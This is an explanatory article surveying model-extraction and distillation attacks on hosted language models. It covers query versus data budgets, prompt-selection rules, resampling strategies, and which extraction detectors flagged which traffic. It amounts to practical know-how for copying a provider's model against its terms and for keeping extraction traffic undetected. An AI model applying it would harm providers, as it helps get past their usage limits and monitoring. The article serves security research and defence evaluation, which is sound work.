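# Query-limited and data-limited attackers on hosted language models

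## What does it mean to be short of queries or short of data?

A hosted language model is one that outsiders can use only through its provider's interface. The provider keeps the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, on its own machines. A user or their program sends a piece of text, called the prompt, and receives an answer. Each exchange is a query, or call. A user can send the same prompt in many calls, and the answers usually differ because most models choose their words partly at random.

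People attack hosted models by sending them queries. Some want to copy the model, while others want private data from its training or answers that its safeguards should block. An attacker needs both queries and data worth sending in them, and can run out of either.

The clearest case is copying a model through distillation, in which a developer collects the answers of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce the same answers. In a simple version of this, Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, put 10,000 prompts (maths problems, programming tasks and general requests) to Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model standing in for a hosted one, and trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the replies. The student solved 67.8% of a 500-problem maths test. Developers routinely distil their own models to get ones that are cheaper to run. Distillation becomes an attack when the teacher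 belongs to a provider whose terms forbid it. The broader term is model extraction, which RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short security guide, describes as replicating a deployed model's functionality by systematically querying it. The term also covers attempts to recover the model's weights.

### Two budgets and an interface

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a distillation attacker by a triple, (Q, D, P). Q is the query budget, the total number of calls the attacker can make. D is the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has available. P is the interface profile, a description of what the provider lets a user send, what the provider does to the output, and what the user finally receives.

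Each part of P varies between providers and over time. On the input side, DeepSeek lets users write the first words of the model's answer (a "prefill"), while Anthropic removed that option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Between input and output, OpenAI replaces the step-by-step reasoning of its o-series models with summaries. On the output side, many providers used to return the probability of each word but have since restricted it. Such choices can matter more than either budget. When Jiang removed the working from the teacher's answers and kept only the results, a student trained on the same 10,000 prompts scored 31.4% on the maths test instead of 67.8%.

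Libon and colleagues count only calls and prompts against the attacker. They treat everything the attacker does on its own computers as free, including cleaning up the answers, throwing out bad ones and training the student. Training takes expensive chips, but they leave it out because the provider controls access to the interface and has no say over what happens afterwards. A defence also offers little protection if it works only when the attacker doesn't clean its data. The simplification means that the scheme can't distinguish between two attackers with identical budgets and very different amounts of hardware. It also doesn't fit an attacker that uses a local model to write new prompts. The computing is free but the prompts are supposed to count, so D is no longer a fixed stock and depends on how good the generated prompts are.

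Money, usage quotas, rate limits and the provider's monitoring for suspicious activity all limit Q. The amount of money needed can be small. OpenAI prices GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, from $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so sending 50,000 prompts of 200 tokens each costs $100 before any charge for the answers. An attacker may reach the provider's usage limits before running out of money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers describes limits on requests and tokens within a given period, which vary with the customer's usage tier. D is limited by the work of finding or writing prompts that draw out the ability the attacker wants. Libon and colleagues argue that this work is costly at scale, so an attacker can't simply order more prompts when it runs out.

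### Two attackers

An attacker with 50,000 prompts (D) and 5,000 calls (Q) is query-limited, because Q is smaller than D. At least 45,000 of its prompts will go unsent, so its main decision is which ones to send. An attacker with 5,000 prompts and 50,000 calls is data-limited. It can send every prompt once and still have 45,000 calls left, so it has to decide whether to send the same prompts again (resampling) or find new prompts.

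A query-limited attacker, unlike a data-limited one, still has unsent prompts, and it gets more correct answers by sending those than by retrying failed ones. Suppose the teacher gets 80% of the prompts right on a first try, and the attacker can check answers and wants only correct ones. Sending 5,000 different prompts once each yields about 4,000 correct answers. Retrying a failed prompt would use a call that could have gone to a new one, and the retry is less likely to succeed because failed prompts are likely to be harder than average. An attacker who particularly wants the hard problems might retry them anyway.

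The data-limited attacker uses 5,000 calls on the first pass, which leaves about 1,000 failures. It has no new prompts to try, so it can use its remaining calls to retry each failure 45 more times or to collect nine more answers to every prompt it has.

When Q equals D, the attacker has just enough queries to send each prompt once. Libon and colleagues let the attacker decide how to allocate its queries in every regime, so it may instead skip some prompts and send others twice.

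All of this assumes that a second call with the same prompt returns something new, and whether it does depends on P. The teacher model in Jiang's work always chose the most probable next token, and Jiang stored each answer for reuse. If a hosted model behaved like that, the data-limited attacker's extra 45,000 calls would return copies of answers it already had.

### Why most studies count only queries

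Most of the literature gives the attacker one budget that covers both queries and data. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the standard attacker by a single query budget B, and N queries yield N training pairs. Tests of defences also use one budget. Libon and colleagues list six studies, including *DistillGuard*, of defences that alter the teacher's output. In these studies the attacker sends each prompt exactly once, so the size of the benchmark fixes both the number of queries and the amount of data.

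Part of the explanation is probably that early extraction work attacked classifiers, models that return a label such as "cat" or "positive review". A classifier normally gives the same input the same label every time, so a repeat call is worthless and the number of useful queries can't exceed the number of inputs. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) did distinguish the two quantities. Its attacker held a large pool of public images or text but could label only 30,000 items, 30% of the pool. It trained a substitute on the labels it had, ran the substitute over the whole pool, and used the results to choose the next batch to send. This attacker was query-limited, though the paper did not use the term. The classifier setting could not produce the opposite case, an attacker with more calls than inputs and a use for the extra ones.

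Convenience must account for some of the rest, since a benchmark has a fixed number of questions and it is natural to send each one once. Jiang also gives a principled reason, which is that the one-call-per-prompt attacker is the weakest worth testing, and a defence that fails against it will fail against stronger ones. That is right, but a provider deciding whether to deploy a defence wants to know whether one that holds against the weak attacker will also hold against an attacker who can make more calls, and the single-budget test can't show that.

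A single number also doesn't show how many different prompts the attacker used. "Ten thousand queries" may mean 10,000 prompts sent once or 1,000 prompts sent ten times each. Libon and colleagues point out that the cost of more calls scales very differently from the cost of more good prompts. Another thousand calls cost the list price, if the cap allows them, while another thousand graduate-level chemistry questions could take a specialist weeks to write.

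### The kind of data

D counts only suitable prompts, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which prompts are suitable. Plain unlabelled text is nearly unlimited, since anyone can download an encyclopaedia and send its sentences to a model. Seed prompts are a small starting set, perhaps a hundred good examples of the task, from which the attacker hopes to make more. Their value depends on the prompts made from them, so setting D = 100 may badly understate the attacker's position. Attackers are usually short of in-distribution data, which are inputs that resemble those the model was trained for or those on which the copy must perform.

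Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) measured how much this last asset helps in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*. One of their targets was an image classifier with 95.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. An attacker who queried it with only a tenth of its real training images built a copy with 79.21% accuracy. With half of the images, the copy reached 92.09%. The researchers then let attackers add queries using other material, such as random noise or pictures from different collections, until the total number of queries equalled the size of the original training set. This helped mainly attackers who had few real images. One holding 1% of them improved by up to 50%, while one holding half improved by at most 1.4%, despite tens of thousands of extra queries.

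That result came from classifiers and doesn't carry over directly to chat models. A general-purpose chat model has been trained on so much text that almost any sensible request is within its range. An attacker copying one probably needs prompts that resemble the tasks the student will face and draw out what the teacher is good at. In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained the same student language model from the same teacher on different sets of 48 prompts. The student averaged 42.8 on competition maths with prompts from DeepMath, a set of maths problems, and 31.1 with prompts from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Giving the GSM8K run about as much total teacher feedback as the DeepMath run didn't close the gap.

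The value of a prompt collection also depends partly on which model it is sent to. Under a teacher with extra training in maths, maths prompts beat programming prompts on the maths tests by 46.51 to 30.89. When Wang and colleagues kept the student and both sets of prompts but switched to a teacher with extra training in programming, the programming prompts won on the same tests by 34.06 to 24.84. The exact gaps may not carry over to hosted models, because in this method the teacher scores the student's own answers token by token, which gives an attacker much more than an interface that returns only text would.

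### Which limit binds?

An attacker can quickly compare Q with D, without running an experiment, to see whether it must leave prompts unsent or will have calls left over. This comparison doesn't show where additional money would help most. To find that out, the attacker can increase each budget separately by the same amount of money and see which increase improves the attack more, measured either by how well the student solves tasks (capability) or by how closely it matches the teacher (fidelity). The budget that produces the larger gain is the binding one.

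This way of thinking is older than language models. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied people who pay error-prone human workers to label training examples. Getting a new example costs C_U, and each label costs C_L. The buyer can therefore pay C_U + C_L for a new labelled example or C_L for a second opinion on an old one. Put a prompt in place of the example and a call in place of the label, and the attacker's bill is

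cost = (price of a prompt × D) + (price of a call × Q).

Shafran and colleagues calculate the total cost more simply, as the number of points times the sum of the labelling and collection costs per point. This is the special case in which the attacker sends each prompt once.

For the two attackers above, the tests will usually agree. Suppose, using invented figures, that a call costs 5 cents including the answer and a good prompt costs $1 to write. With $500, the query-limited attacker can buy 10,000 more calls, which triples its training set from 5,000 answers to 15,000. It could instead buy 500 more prompts, but it already has 45,000 that it can't send. The data-limited attacker can use the same money to go from ten answers per prompt to twelve, or to get 10% more prompts, which it can send immediately with calls it already has. Prompts look like the better purchase for this attacker, but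 that judgment relies on a guess about how much an eleventh answer to the same prompt is worth. Where the provider caps calls outright, the comparison also has to include the wait or the cost of a higher usage tier, which may change the result.

The guess from counting can be wrong. In one experiment, Sheng and colleagues started with 100 examples whose labels were right only 60% of the time. Buying another label for one of those examples raised accuracy more than buying a label for a new example, even though the new examples themselves were free. A learner in that position soon has many more labels than examples, so counting would class it as data-limited, but it should still spend its money on more labels for the examples it has. With 50 examples and labels that were right 80% of the time, labelling new examples raised accuracy more. The better choice depended on how noisy the labels were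 and how much the learner could still gain from new examples. The analogy is imperfect because Sheng and colleagues simulated labellers who err independently, whereas one teacher asked ten times will tend to repeat its mistakes.

Distillation shows similar mismatches. When Libon and colleagues attacked a teacher whose provider deliberately garbles its output, student accuracy kept rising as Q grew from D to 4D. Without that defence, the extra calls added almost nothing. They held D fixed, so the result shows that more calls can still help a data-limited attacker, but not whether new prompts would have helped more. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. Training on 500 maths problems with 128 sampled answers each worked about as well as training on 16,000 problems with four each. An attacker with 500 problems and 64,000 calls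 is data-limited by a factor of 128, yet having 32 times as many problems would have helped very little at that number of calls.

Counting can also make a data-limited attacker look query-limited. Suppose an attacker wants a copy that writes good software, and has 50,000 encyclopaedia sentences and 5,000 calls. It looks query-limited because it has more sentences than calls. But more calls would only let it send more encyclopaedia sentences, and a few hundred real programming tasks would very likely improve the student more. The mistake is including unsuitable prompts in D. If D counts only suitable prompts, it is close to zero and the attacker is data-limited.

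## What can an attacker do with many prompts and few calls?

A query-limited attacker with a pool of D prompts wants to send the Q whose answers would train the best student, but it can't tell how useful an answer is until it has used a call to get it. It therefore has to rank the prompts by properties it can compute on its own machines, such as a prompt's topic or how badly the student handles it.

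Libon and colleagues did not test an attacker with many prompts and few calls, though they expected that actively selecting prompts could work better than choosing them at random. Most of the evidence comes from work on distilling models to save money and from older attacks on classifiers.

### Rules for choosing

Uniform random sampling gives every prompt the same chance, Q/D, of being sent. It needs no model, and the sample has roughly the same mix of topics as the pool. Stratified sampling makes the mix exact. The attacker sorts the pool into categories and draws w_c × Q prompts at random from each category c, where w_c is that category's share of the pool. With 1,000 calls and a pool that is 12% programming, the attacker sends 120 programming prompts, while uniform sampling would usually send between 100 and 140.

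Uncertainty sampling favours prompts on which the current student is least sure. For a student that sorts text into classes, a common score is

u(x) = 1 − p(ŷ | x),

where ŷ is the class to which the student gives the highest probability. If it gives each of four classes a probability of 0.25, the prompt scores 0.75, the maximum. If it gives one class 0.97, the prompt scores 0.03. The attacker applies the rule in rounds, as Pal and colleagues did, and retrains the student after each batch of answers.

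*LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses of this rule. The scores come from a student that has seen very few examples, so the rule can keep picking similar prompts from one confusing part of the pool. It is also slow, because it scores the whole pool in every round to find the most uncertain prompt. The researchers instead draw prompts at random and accept each one with a probability that rises with its uncertainty. This still lets some easy prompts through, and it avoids ranking the pool. The researchers work at the US Federal Reserve and wanted a cheap way to classify large collections of text. In the best case, their method needed 80% fewer labelled examples than random sampling. They tested it only on classification tasks.

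Another option is to send the prompts on which teacher and student disagree most. If T(x) and S(x) are their answers and e turns an answer into a vector that represents its meaning, the score can be

d(x) = 1 − cos(e(T(x)), e(S(x))).

But obtaining T(x) requires a call, so an attacker who applied this rule literally would use one on every prompt it ranked and then have no reason to rank them. In practice, it would need a substitute, such as disagreement between two versions of its own student.

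Coverage rules spread the calls over the pool. The attacker turns each prompt into a vector and runs a clustering algorithm, which groups prompts that lie close together. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, made as many clusters as they had queries and sent the prompt nearest the centre of each:

x_i = the prompt x in cluster i with the smallest 1 − cos(x, centre_i).

Near-duplicates usually land in the same cluster, so the attacker pays for only one of them.

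Coverage can also be combined with difficulty, as Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *BRIDGE*, did. They made only 16 clusters and gave each a quota of calls in proportion to its size, with a minimum so that small clusters were not ignored:

q_c = max(q_min, ⌊w_c × Q⌋).

With 1,000 calls the minimum works out at six, so a cluster with 0.1% of the prompts gets six calls instead of one (before a final adjustment that makes the quotas add up to Q). Within each cluster, they ranked prompts by

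s(x) = α × difficulty + (1 − α) × distance.

Distance is how far the prompt lies from a few well-spread reference prompts. Difficulty is −log p(y* | x), which is higher when a local model gives less probability to the correct answer y*. Both run from 0 to 1, and α was 0.5. Unlike plain uncertainty, this difficulty score identifies prompts that the local model gets confidently wrong, but to compute it the attacker must already know the correct answer to every prompt in the pool.

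This scoring costs much less than calling the hosted model. Le and colleagues estimate that a GPT-4 query costs one to three cents and a pass through a local 7-billion-parameter model costs less than a hundredth of a cent, so an attacker can score at least 100 prompts for the price of sending one.

### How much does choosing help?

Choosing which prompts to send helped a great deal in the attacks on classifiers. Dai and colleagues copied four small text classifiers using sentences from Wikipedia, and measured how often the copy gave the same label as the original. Against a hate-speech detector, 191 queries produced 75.8% agreement with their method, 53.2% with uncertainty sampling and 45.2% with random sampling. With 574 queries, uncertainty sampling was almost as good as their method (78.7% against 81.0%), while random sampling reached only 47.7%. Wikipedia contains very little hate speech,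 and in random samples one label could outnumber the other by 30 to 1. A copy trained on such an unbalanced set can do well on it by giving nearly every sentence the same label.

Much of the gain seems to have come from discarding irrelevant sentences. Before clustering, Dai and colleagues used a separate language model to keep only sentences that fitted a description of the task, such as "This is a movie review." Results got worse at every budget when they removed this filter. Removing the clustering mattered less as the budget grew, as one would expect, because an attacker with enough queries for every filtered sentence doesn't have to choose among them.

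Using a better source of prompts raised agreement even more than selecting them carefully. Against a classifier of film reviews, 120 Wikipedia sentences picked by the full method gave 65.3% agreement, compared with 53.4% for random ones. Drawing 120 reviews at random from the classifier's own training data gave 75.5%, and random reviews from a different collection gave 70.8%. Most of the Wikipedia sentences were not suitable prompts, and the filter worked by finding those that belonged in D.

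Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, tested selection on a pool without such junk prompts. The pool held 4,000 prompts in ten categories, including coding, summarising and safety questions, all written to bring out some aspect of a chat model's behaviour. The teacher was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the student was the 0.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. Hasan compared stratified random sampling with two forms of disagreement sampling, both starting from a student trained on 500 answers. One took the highest-scoring prompts in the whole pool, and the other took the highest-scoring prompts in each category. The table gives the average similarity in meaning between the student's and the teacher's answers to 1,000 other prompts.

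| Calls | Stratified random | Disagreement, whole pool | Disagreement, by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8451 | 0.8449 | 0.8455 |
| 2,000 | 0.8533 | 0.8515 | 0.8511 |
| 4,000 | 0.8625 | 0.8597 | 0.8615 |

No selection rule wins consistently, and the differences are probably noise. With 4,000 calls and 4,000 prompts, every rule should have sent all 4,000 prompts, yet the scores differ by 0.0028, more than at either smaller budget. Disagreement sampling did not win even though Hasan had already collected the teacher's answers to the whole pool, an advantage a real attacker would lack. The stated budgets count only the answers used for training.

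The number of calls made a clearer difference. The student scored 0.788 before distillation, 0.834 after 500 random calls and 0.8625 after 4,000, so the first 500 calls produced about 60% of the improvement. Hasan suggests that disagreement sampling uses too many calls on outliers and too few on ordinary prompts. Stratified sampling already covers every category, so a more sophisticated rule can add little.

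Le and colleagues did find that selecting prompts worked better than choosing them at random, in medical multiple-choice questions with GPT-4 as the teacher. They used GPT-4's answers to train a 7-billion-parameter "teacher assistant", which then taught three students of under a billion parameters. The students averaged 33.3% when the assistant learned from selected prompts, and 27.8% when it learned from the same number of random ones. Both scores are poor, since the questions have four options and guessing gets 25%. The gap ranged from 0.3 points for one student to 12.1 for another, but the paper lists the same three selected-prompt scores against different students in another table, so the average is more reliable than any one student's gap.

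The assistant is the more worrying model for a provider. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 86.1% with GPT-4's answers to 10% of the questions, while GPT-4 scored 94.3%. Raising that share from 20% to 70% added only about four percentage points. Le and colleagues report the comparison with random choice only for the tiny students, so it's unclear how much of the assistant's gain came from choosing the questions well.

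One likely reason selection helps more with classifiers is that each answer contains less information. A call to a classifier is wasted if the student could have predicted the label. A chat model returns hundreds of words, so even an easy prompt gives the student a full example of how the teacher explains, formats and qualifies an answer. A later section covers how far active learning can reduce the number of labels in theory.

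A query-limited attacker could also send fewer prompts and retry the ones that were answered wrongly. Libon and colleagues ran the nearest test, with Q equal to D, against a teacher whose provider garbled its output. They let the attacker retry a wrong answer up to one, two or three times, which left other prompts unsent. On average, the resulting students were about as accurate as one trained on a single answer to every prompt, so retrying didn't help even though wrong answers were unusually common.

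### Six attacks on the same model

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of extraction attacks at fixed budgets. The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers built a pool of 100,000 prompts, 80% from real chatbot conversations and the rest from public collections of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. They put the pool in one fixed order and took the first 100, 1,000 or 10,000 prompts. An attacker drawing on this pool is query-limited at every budget and in effect selects prompts at random.

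Four of the attacks send prompts from the pool unchanged and differ in how they train the student:

- SeqKD trains it directly on the teacher's answers.
- SODA starts from the SeqKD student and trains it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
- LoRD has the student write several candidate answers during training and uses the teacher's answers to steer it towards the better ones.
- GAD trains another model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and trains the student until the two are hard to tell apart.

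Model Leeching instead puts pool prompts into templates and keeps only the answer text it can parse from each reply. QEDKS is the only attack here that makes its own data rather than using the pool. It generates its prompts from three seeds, using templates and follow-up questions.

Liu and colleagues measured capability as average accuracy on six tests, and fidelity as the similarity between the student's and the teacher's answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts. A fidelity of 1 means a perfect match, and unrelated texts score around 0. They ran all six attacks with 1,000 calls, and four of them also with 100 and 10,000 calls.

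| Attack | Accuracy (%) at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 calls | Fidelity at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70 / 61.10 / 60.54 | 0.343 / 0.337 / 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86 / 61.12 / 61.44 | 0.344 / 0.338 / 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68 / 61.05 / 56.30 | 0.337 / 0.073 / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88 / 59.10 / 57.69 | 0.350 / 0.349 / 0.350 |
| LoRD | – / 57.41 / – | – / 0.289 / – |
| GAD | – / 55.80 / – | – / 0.148 / – |

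At 1,000 calls, SeqKD, SODA and Model Leeching had nearly the same average accuracy, and the more elaborate LoRD and GAD did worse. Scores varied widely between tests. GAD had the best score on school maths (86.1%) and by far the worst on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge (35.1%). More than half of the four-word sequences in GAD's answers were also repeats.

The attacks also ranked differently on capability and fidelity. Model Leeching was near the top on accuracy but last on fidelity, presumably because a student trained only on the parsed answers never learns how the teacher writes. QEDKS matched the teacher's answers most closely but was two points behind the leaders on accuracy. The best choice of attack therefore depends on whether the attacker wants a cheap problem-solver or a convincing imitation.

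### Why did more calls not help?

A hundredfold increase in calls raised SODA's accuracy by 0.6 points and made the other three attacks worse. The fidelity of SeqKD and SODA fell by more than half between 1,000 and 10,000 calls, while the share of repeated four-word sequences in their answers rose from about 12% to over 40%.

In principle, a bigger budget can't hurt an attacker, who can train on the first 1,000 answers and ignore the rest. These declines must therefore come from how the attacks used the answers. Liu and colleagues attribute them to the design of each attack. This explanation fits Model Leeching well, since training on more parsed answers moves the student further from the teacher's style. It is less convincing for SeqKD, because a student that trains on the teacher's complete answers should become more like the teacher as it sees more of them, as Hasan's student did.

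The training settings may partly explain this poor result. Liu and colleagues didn't adjust them for each budget, so ten times as many answers also meant ten times as many updates to the student. They also always kept the final version of the student, without checking whether an earlier one was better. An attacker who checked the student during training would probably have noticed the repetition and stopped. The benchmark shows that the extra 9,000 calls didn't help with these settings, but they might help with others.

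### What could the student already do?

There may also have been very little capability left for these attacks to extract. Liu and colleagues don't report the student's score before extraction, but the SeqKD run with 100 calls gives an approximation. It went through the 100 answers once, in groups of 32, so it made only about three small updates, which barely change a model. The student scored 60.7% after that run and 60.5% after 10,000 calls. It therefore probably had almost all of its ability on these tests before extraction. This is unsurprising, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is already a finished chat model from the same family as the teacher. Much of the student's fidelity was probably present before extraction too.

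A better measure of what an attack achieved is the share of the gap between student and teacher that it closed:

(student after − student before) / (teacher − student before).

By this measure, Le and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter assistant closed about 78% of the gap on the medical questions. The three tiny students closed about 12%.

The student model's starting point can even change which attack looks best. For their tests of defences, Liu and colleagues switched to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student that had not been tuned to follow instructions. With 1,000 calls and no defence, QEDKS reached 63.3% and SeqKD 57.6%, whereas SeqKD had been ahead with the Llama models. The QEDKS prompts may be better suited to an untuned student. But QEDKS also uses about four times as many training updates and a learning rate (the size of each update) ten times higher.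 That could help an untuned model and damage a tuned one, so the reversal is weak evidence about which prompts are better.

### Which traffic did the detectors catch?

Choosing prompts from a large natural pool also affected how visible the attack was. Liu and colleagues ran three detectors on the 1,000 prompts of SeqKD and the 1,000 of QEDKS. The detectors examine only incoming prompts, in batches of 50, so there were 20 batches from each. MMD compares the overall distribution of a batch with that of ordinary traffic. SEAT looks for pairs of prompts that are unusually similar, and PRADA looks for odd patterns in the distances between prompts.

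MMD and SEAT flagged every QEDKS batch, while PRADA flagged none. Of the 20 SeqKD batches, MMD flagged none, and SEAT and PRADA flagged one each. PRADA also wrongly flagged one of the four batches of ordinary traffic kept for testing. The templates and follow-up questions in QEDKS evidently make its prompts resemble one another, whereas real users typed most of the SeqKD prompts.

Four ordinary batches are too few to estimate how often the successful detectors would flag innocent customers. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary traffic would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four. The test also doesn't show how easily active selection can be detected. Prompts picked for difficulty or filtered to one subject no longer have the mix of ordinary traffic, so a detector like MMD might catch them more easily than a random draw.

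### Calls or tokens?

All of these studies measure the budget in queries, and Le and colleagues are unusual in defending the choice. They argue that providers increasingly set limits or price tiers by the number of requests, as well as charging for tokens. Counting queries also makes selection simpler, because the attacker picks a fixed number of prompts instead of fitting answers of different lengths into a token budget. The number of queries is also easy to reproduce, whereas the number of tokens depends on how a model divides up text and how long its answers are.

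The reproducibility argument is a good one for anyone comparing methods. The simplicity argument concerns the researcher's convenience and has no bearing on what an attack costs. The billing argument is half right, since a cap on requests makes calls scarce, but a bill usually depends mainly on tokens. Le and colleagues say they also tracked token costs and their conclusions still held, but they report no figures.

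An attacker who collects long reasoning traces can get far more tokens from each call. If a plain answer takes 300 tokens and an answer with its full working takes 20,000, a thousand calls yield 300,000 tokens of plain answers or 20 million tokens of answers with working. Liu and colleagues capped answers at 1,536 tokens, so their budget of 10,000 calls could return at most about 15 million tokens. The attacker collecting traces gets more than that from a tenth as many calls.

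The model's reasoning is also a large part of what the attacker is paying for. On a set of law questions, Le and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on the correct answers to all of the training questions, and its score rose from 52.0% to 53.2%. Training on GPT-4's reasoning and answers for a tenth of those questions gave a score of 65.8%. Libon and colleagues note that Anthropic, like OpenAI, returns summaries of Claude 4's reasoning instead of the full text. If the provider still charges for the hidden part, an attacker may pay for 20,000 tokens and receive a few hundred, so a careful account would count billed and received tokens separately.

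Comparing selection rules at equal numbers of calls can also give some of them an unfair advantage. Hard questions tend to get longer answers, so a rule that favours hard questions probably gets more tokens from the same number of calls than random sampling does.

One call can also contain several queries. Dai and colleagues attacked a hate-speech detector built on ChatGPT by putting several sentences into each call, and they counted each sentence as a query. Their best copy agreed with ChatGPT on 85.4% of test items after about 1,531 queries, which took fewer calls. A cap on calls would have constrained the attack much less than one would expect from the query count, while a cap on tokens would have counted every sentence.

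## What can an attacker do with few prompts and many calls?

A data-limited attacker can use its spare calls to send the same prompts again. A repeated call may produce a correct answer where the last one was wrong, or a second correct answer reached in a different way. With many answers to the same prompt, the attacker can also estimate how often the teacher gives each answer.

### How many prompts do retries solve?

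Suppose the attacker can recognise a correct answer, and each try succeeds independently with probability p. A prompt stays unsolved after k tries only if all k fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The share of prompts solved is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The attacker stops at the first correct answer, so it makes a second call only when the first try fails, a third only when two tries fail, and so on. The average number of calls per prompt is

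1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(k−1) = [1 − (1 − p)^k] / p.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.6 and the attacker makes at most three tries, it solves 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of its prompts and makes an average of 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 calls per prompt. With 5,000 prompts, it gets about 4,680 correct answers from 7,800 calls. Dividing the share solved by the calls per prompt gives p, so a retry is as productive as a first try.

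That estimate is too optimistic, because real prompts vary in difficulty and most retries go to the hard ones. Suppose the teacher solves half of the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time. Its average is still 60%, but retries succeed much less often.

| | Every prompt at 60% | Half at 95%, half at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of first tries | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate of second tries | 60% | 29% |
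| Success rate of third tries | 60% | 25% |
| Prompts solved within three tries | 93.6% | 78.9% |
| Calls per prompt | 1.56 | 1.68 |

If the teacher always solved 60% of the prompts and never solved the others, retries would add nothing. Putting the average p into the formula always gives an upper limit on the share solved, because (1 − p)^k is convex in p, so variation in p can only raise the average of (1 − p)^k.

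Libon and colleagues saw diminishing returns of this kind on school maths problems with a teacher whose provider garbled its output. The first two retries gave most of the reduction in wrong answers, and at one heavy garbling setting a third of the prompts still had no correct answer after 16 tries. Some prompts have no correct answer. For *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a large set of programming tasks written by another model and removed the roughly 37% on which it failed completely. They suspected most of those tasks were ambiguous or lacked necessary information.

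### Does it matter whether the answers are right?

The calculation treats a wrong answer as worthless. Many developers do the same when they distil a model by rejection sampling, in which they collect several answers to each prompt and train only on those that pass a check.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the check is necessary. They collected 16 answers to each of 3,000 competition maths problems from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and sorted them into 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong answers. They then trained copies of four student models on either the right answers or the wrong ones. On new maths problems, the copies trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers. Training on wrong answers also improved the students' accuracy on the training problems themselves, by 21.5 points for one student, compared with 23.3 points for its counterpart trained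 on right answers.

Adding wrong answers to the training data helped when correct ones were scarce. A student trained on 512 correct answers averaged 20.4% on five maths tests, while one trained on the same answers plus five times as many wrong ones averaged 26.4%. Many of the wrong answers were nearly right, with sensible working and a slip such as starting a product at the wrong term. The result probably doesn't extend to a teacher whose reasoning makes no sense.

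Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, also found little benefit from checking answers. They collected 63,200 answers to maths questions, filtered them by various rules, and trained student models on 31,600 of those left. Discarding answers at random gave 64.8% on maths tests, while keeping those that a GPT model judged correct gave 61.4%. They tried other filters on code and science questions, and no filter in any subject clearly beat training on everything.

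Wu and colleagues got a different result for programming. They generated several solutions to each of 64,000 tasks and kept the one that did best on a set of tests. A student trained on these solutions solved 53.4% of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems, compared with 47.0% for a student trained on unselected solutions. Picking the best of several solutions is stricter than dropping wrong answers, which may explain part of the difference. It is also expensive, because Wu and colleagues needed 1.6 million solutions to select 200,000, and an attacker doing the same would throw away seven of every eight answers it paid for. The comparison leaves open whether a student trained on all 1.6 million solutions would have done better.

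These results help explain why extra calls gave the attacker in Libon and colleagues' study almost no benefit when the provider did not alter the teacher's output. The attacker kept one answer per prompt, so an extra call could only replace a wrong answer with a right one. That replacement gains little if wrong answers train a student nearly as well as right ones. The attacker never used its spare calls to give the student several answers to the same prompt.

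### 500 prompts or 16,000?

Yu and colleagues tested that second use with competition maths problems. They held the total at about 64,000 answers from Qwen3-4B and tried six arrangements, from 500 problems with 128 answers each to 16,000 problems with four each. They dropped the wrong answers and trained four student models on the rest. The table gives each student's average accuracy on five maths tests, with 16 tries at every test problem.

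| Student | Untrained | 500 × 128 | 1,000 × 64 | 2,000 × 32 | 4,000 × 16 | 8,000 × 8 | 16,000 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 27.1 | 27.0 | 26.5 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 44.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 39.1 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |

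Every student improved a great deal, and the number of prompts made almost no difference. The largest gap between two arrangements was 1.5 points, for the smallest student, which did better with fewer prompts.

Yu and colleagues think the students were mainly learning how to work through a problem step by step, using knowledge they already had. To test this, they trained two larger students only on problems each could already solve at least seven times out of eight (444 problems for one and 643 for the other). Both improved about as much as copies trained on 3,000 random problems. If students are mainly learning a way of working, 500 problems are enough to teach it.

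The students may also have had little left to learn after 64,000 answers. In the experiment with 3,000 problems, the same four students trained on only 22,222 correct answers and scored 26.5%, 42.8%, 39.2% and 29.2%, almost the same as in the table. Students that have nearly stopped improving will score the same with any mixture of prompts and answers, so a smaller total would have been a better test of whether the number of prompts matters.

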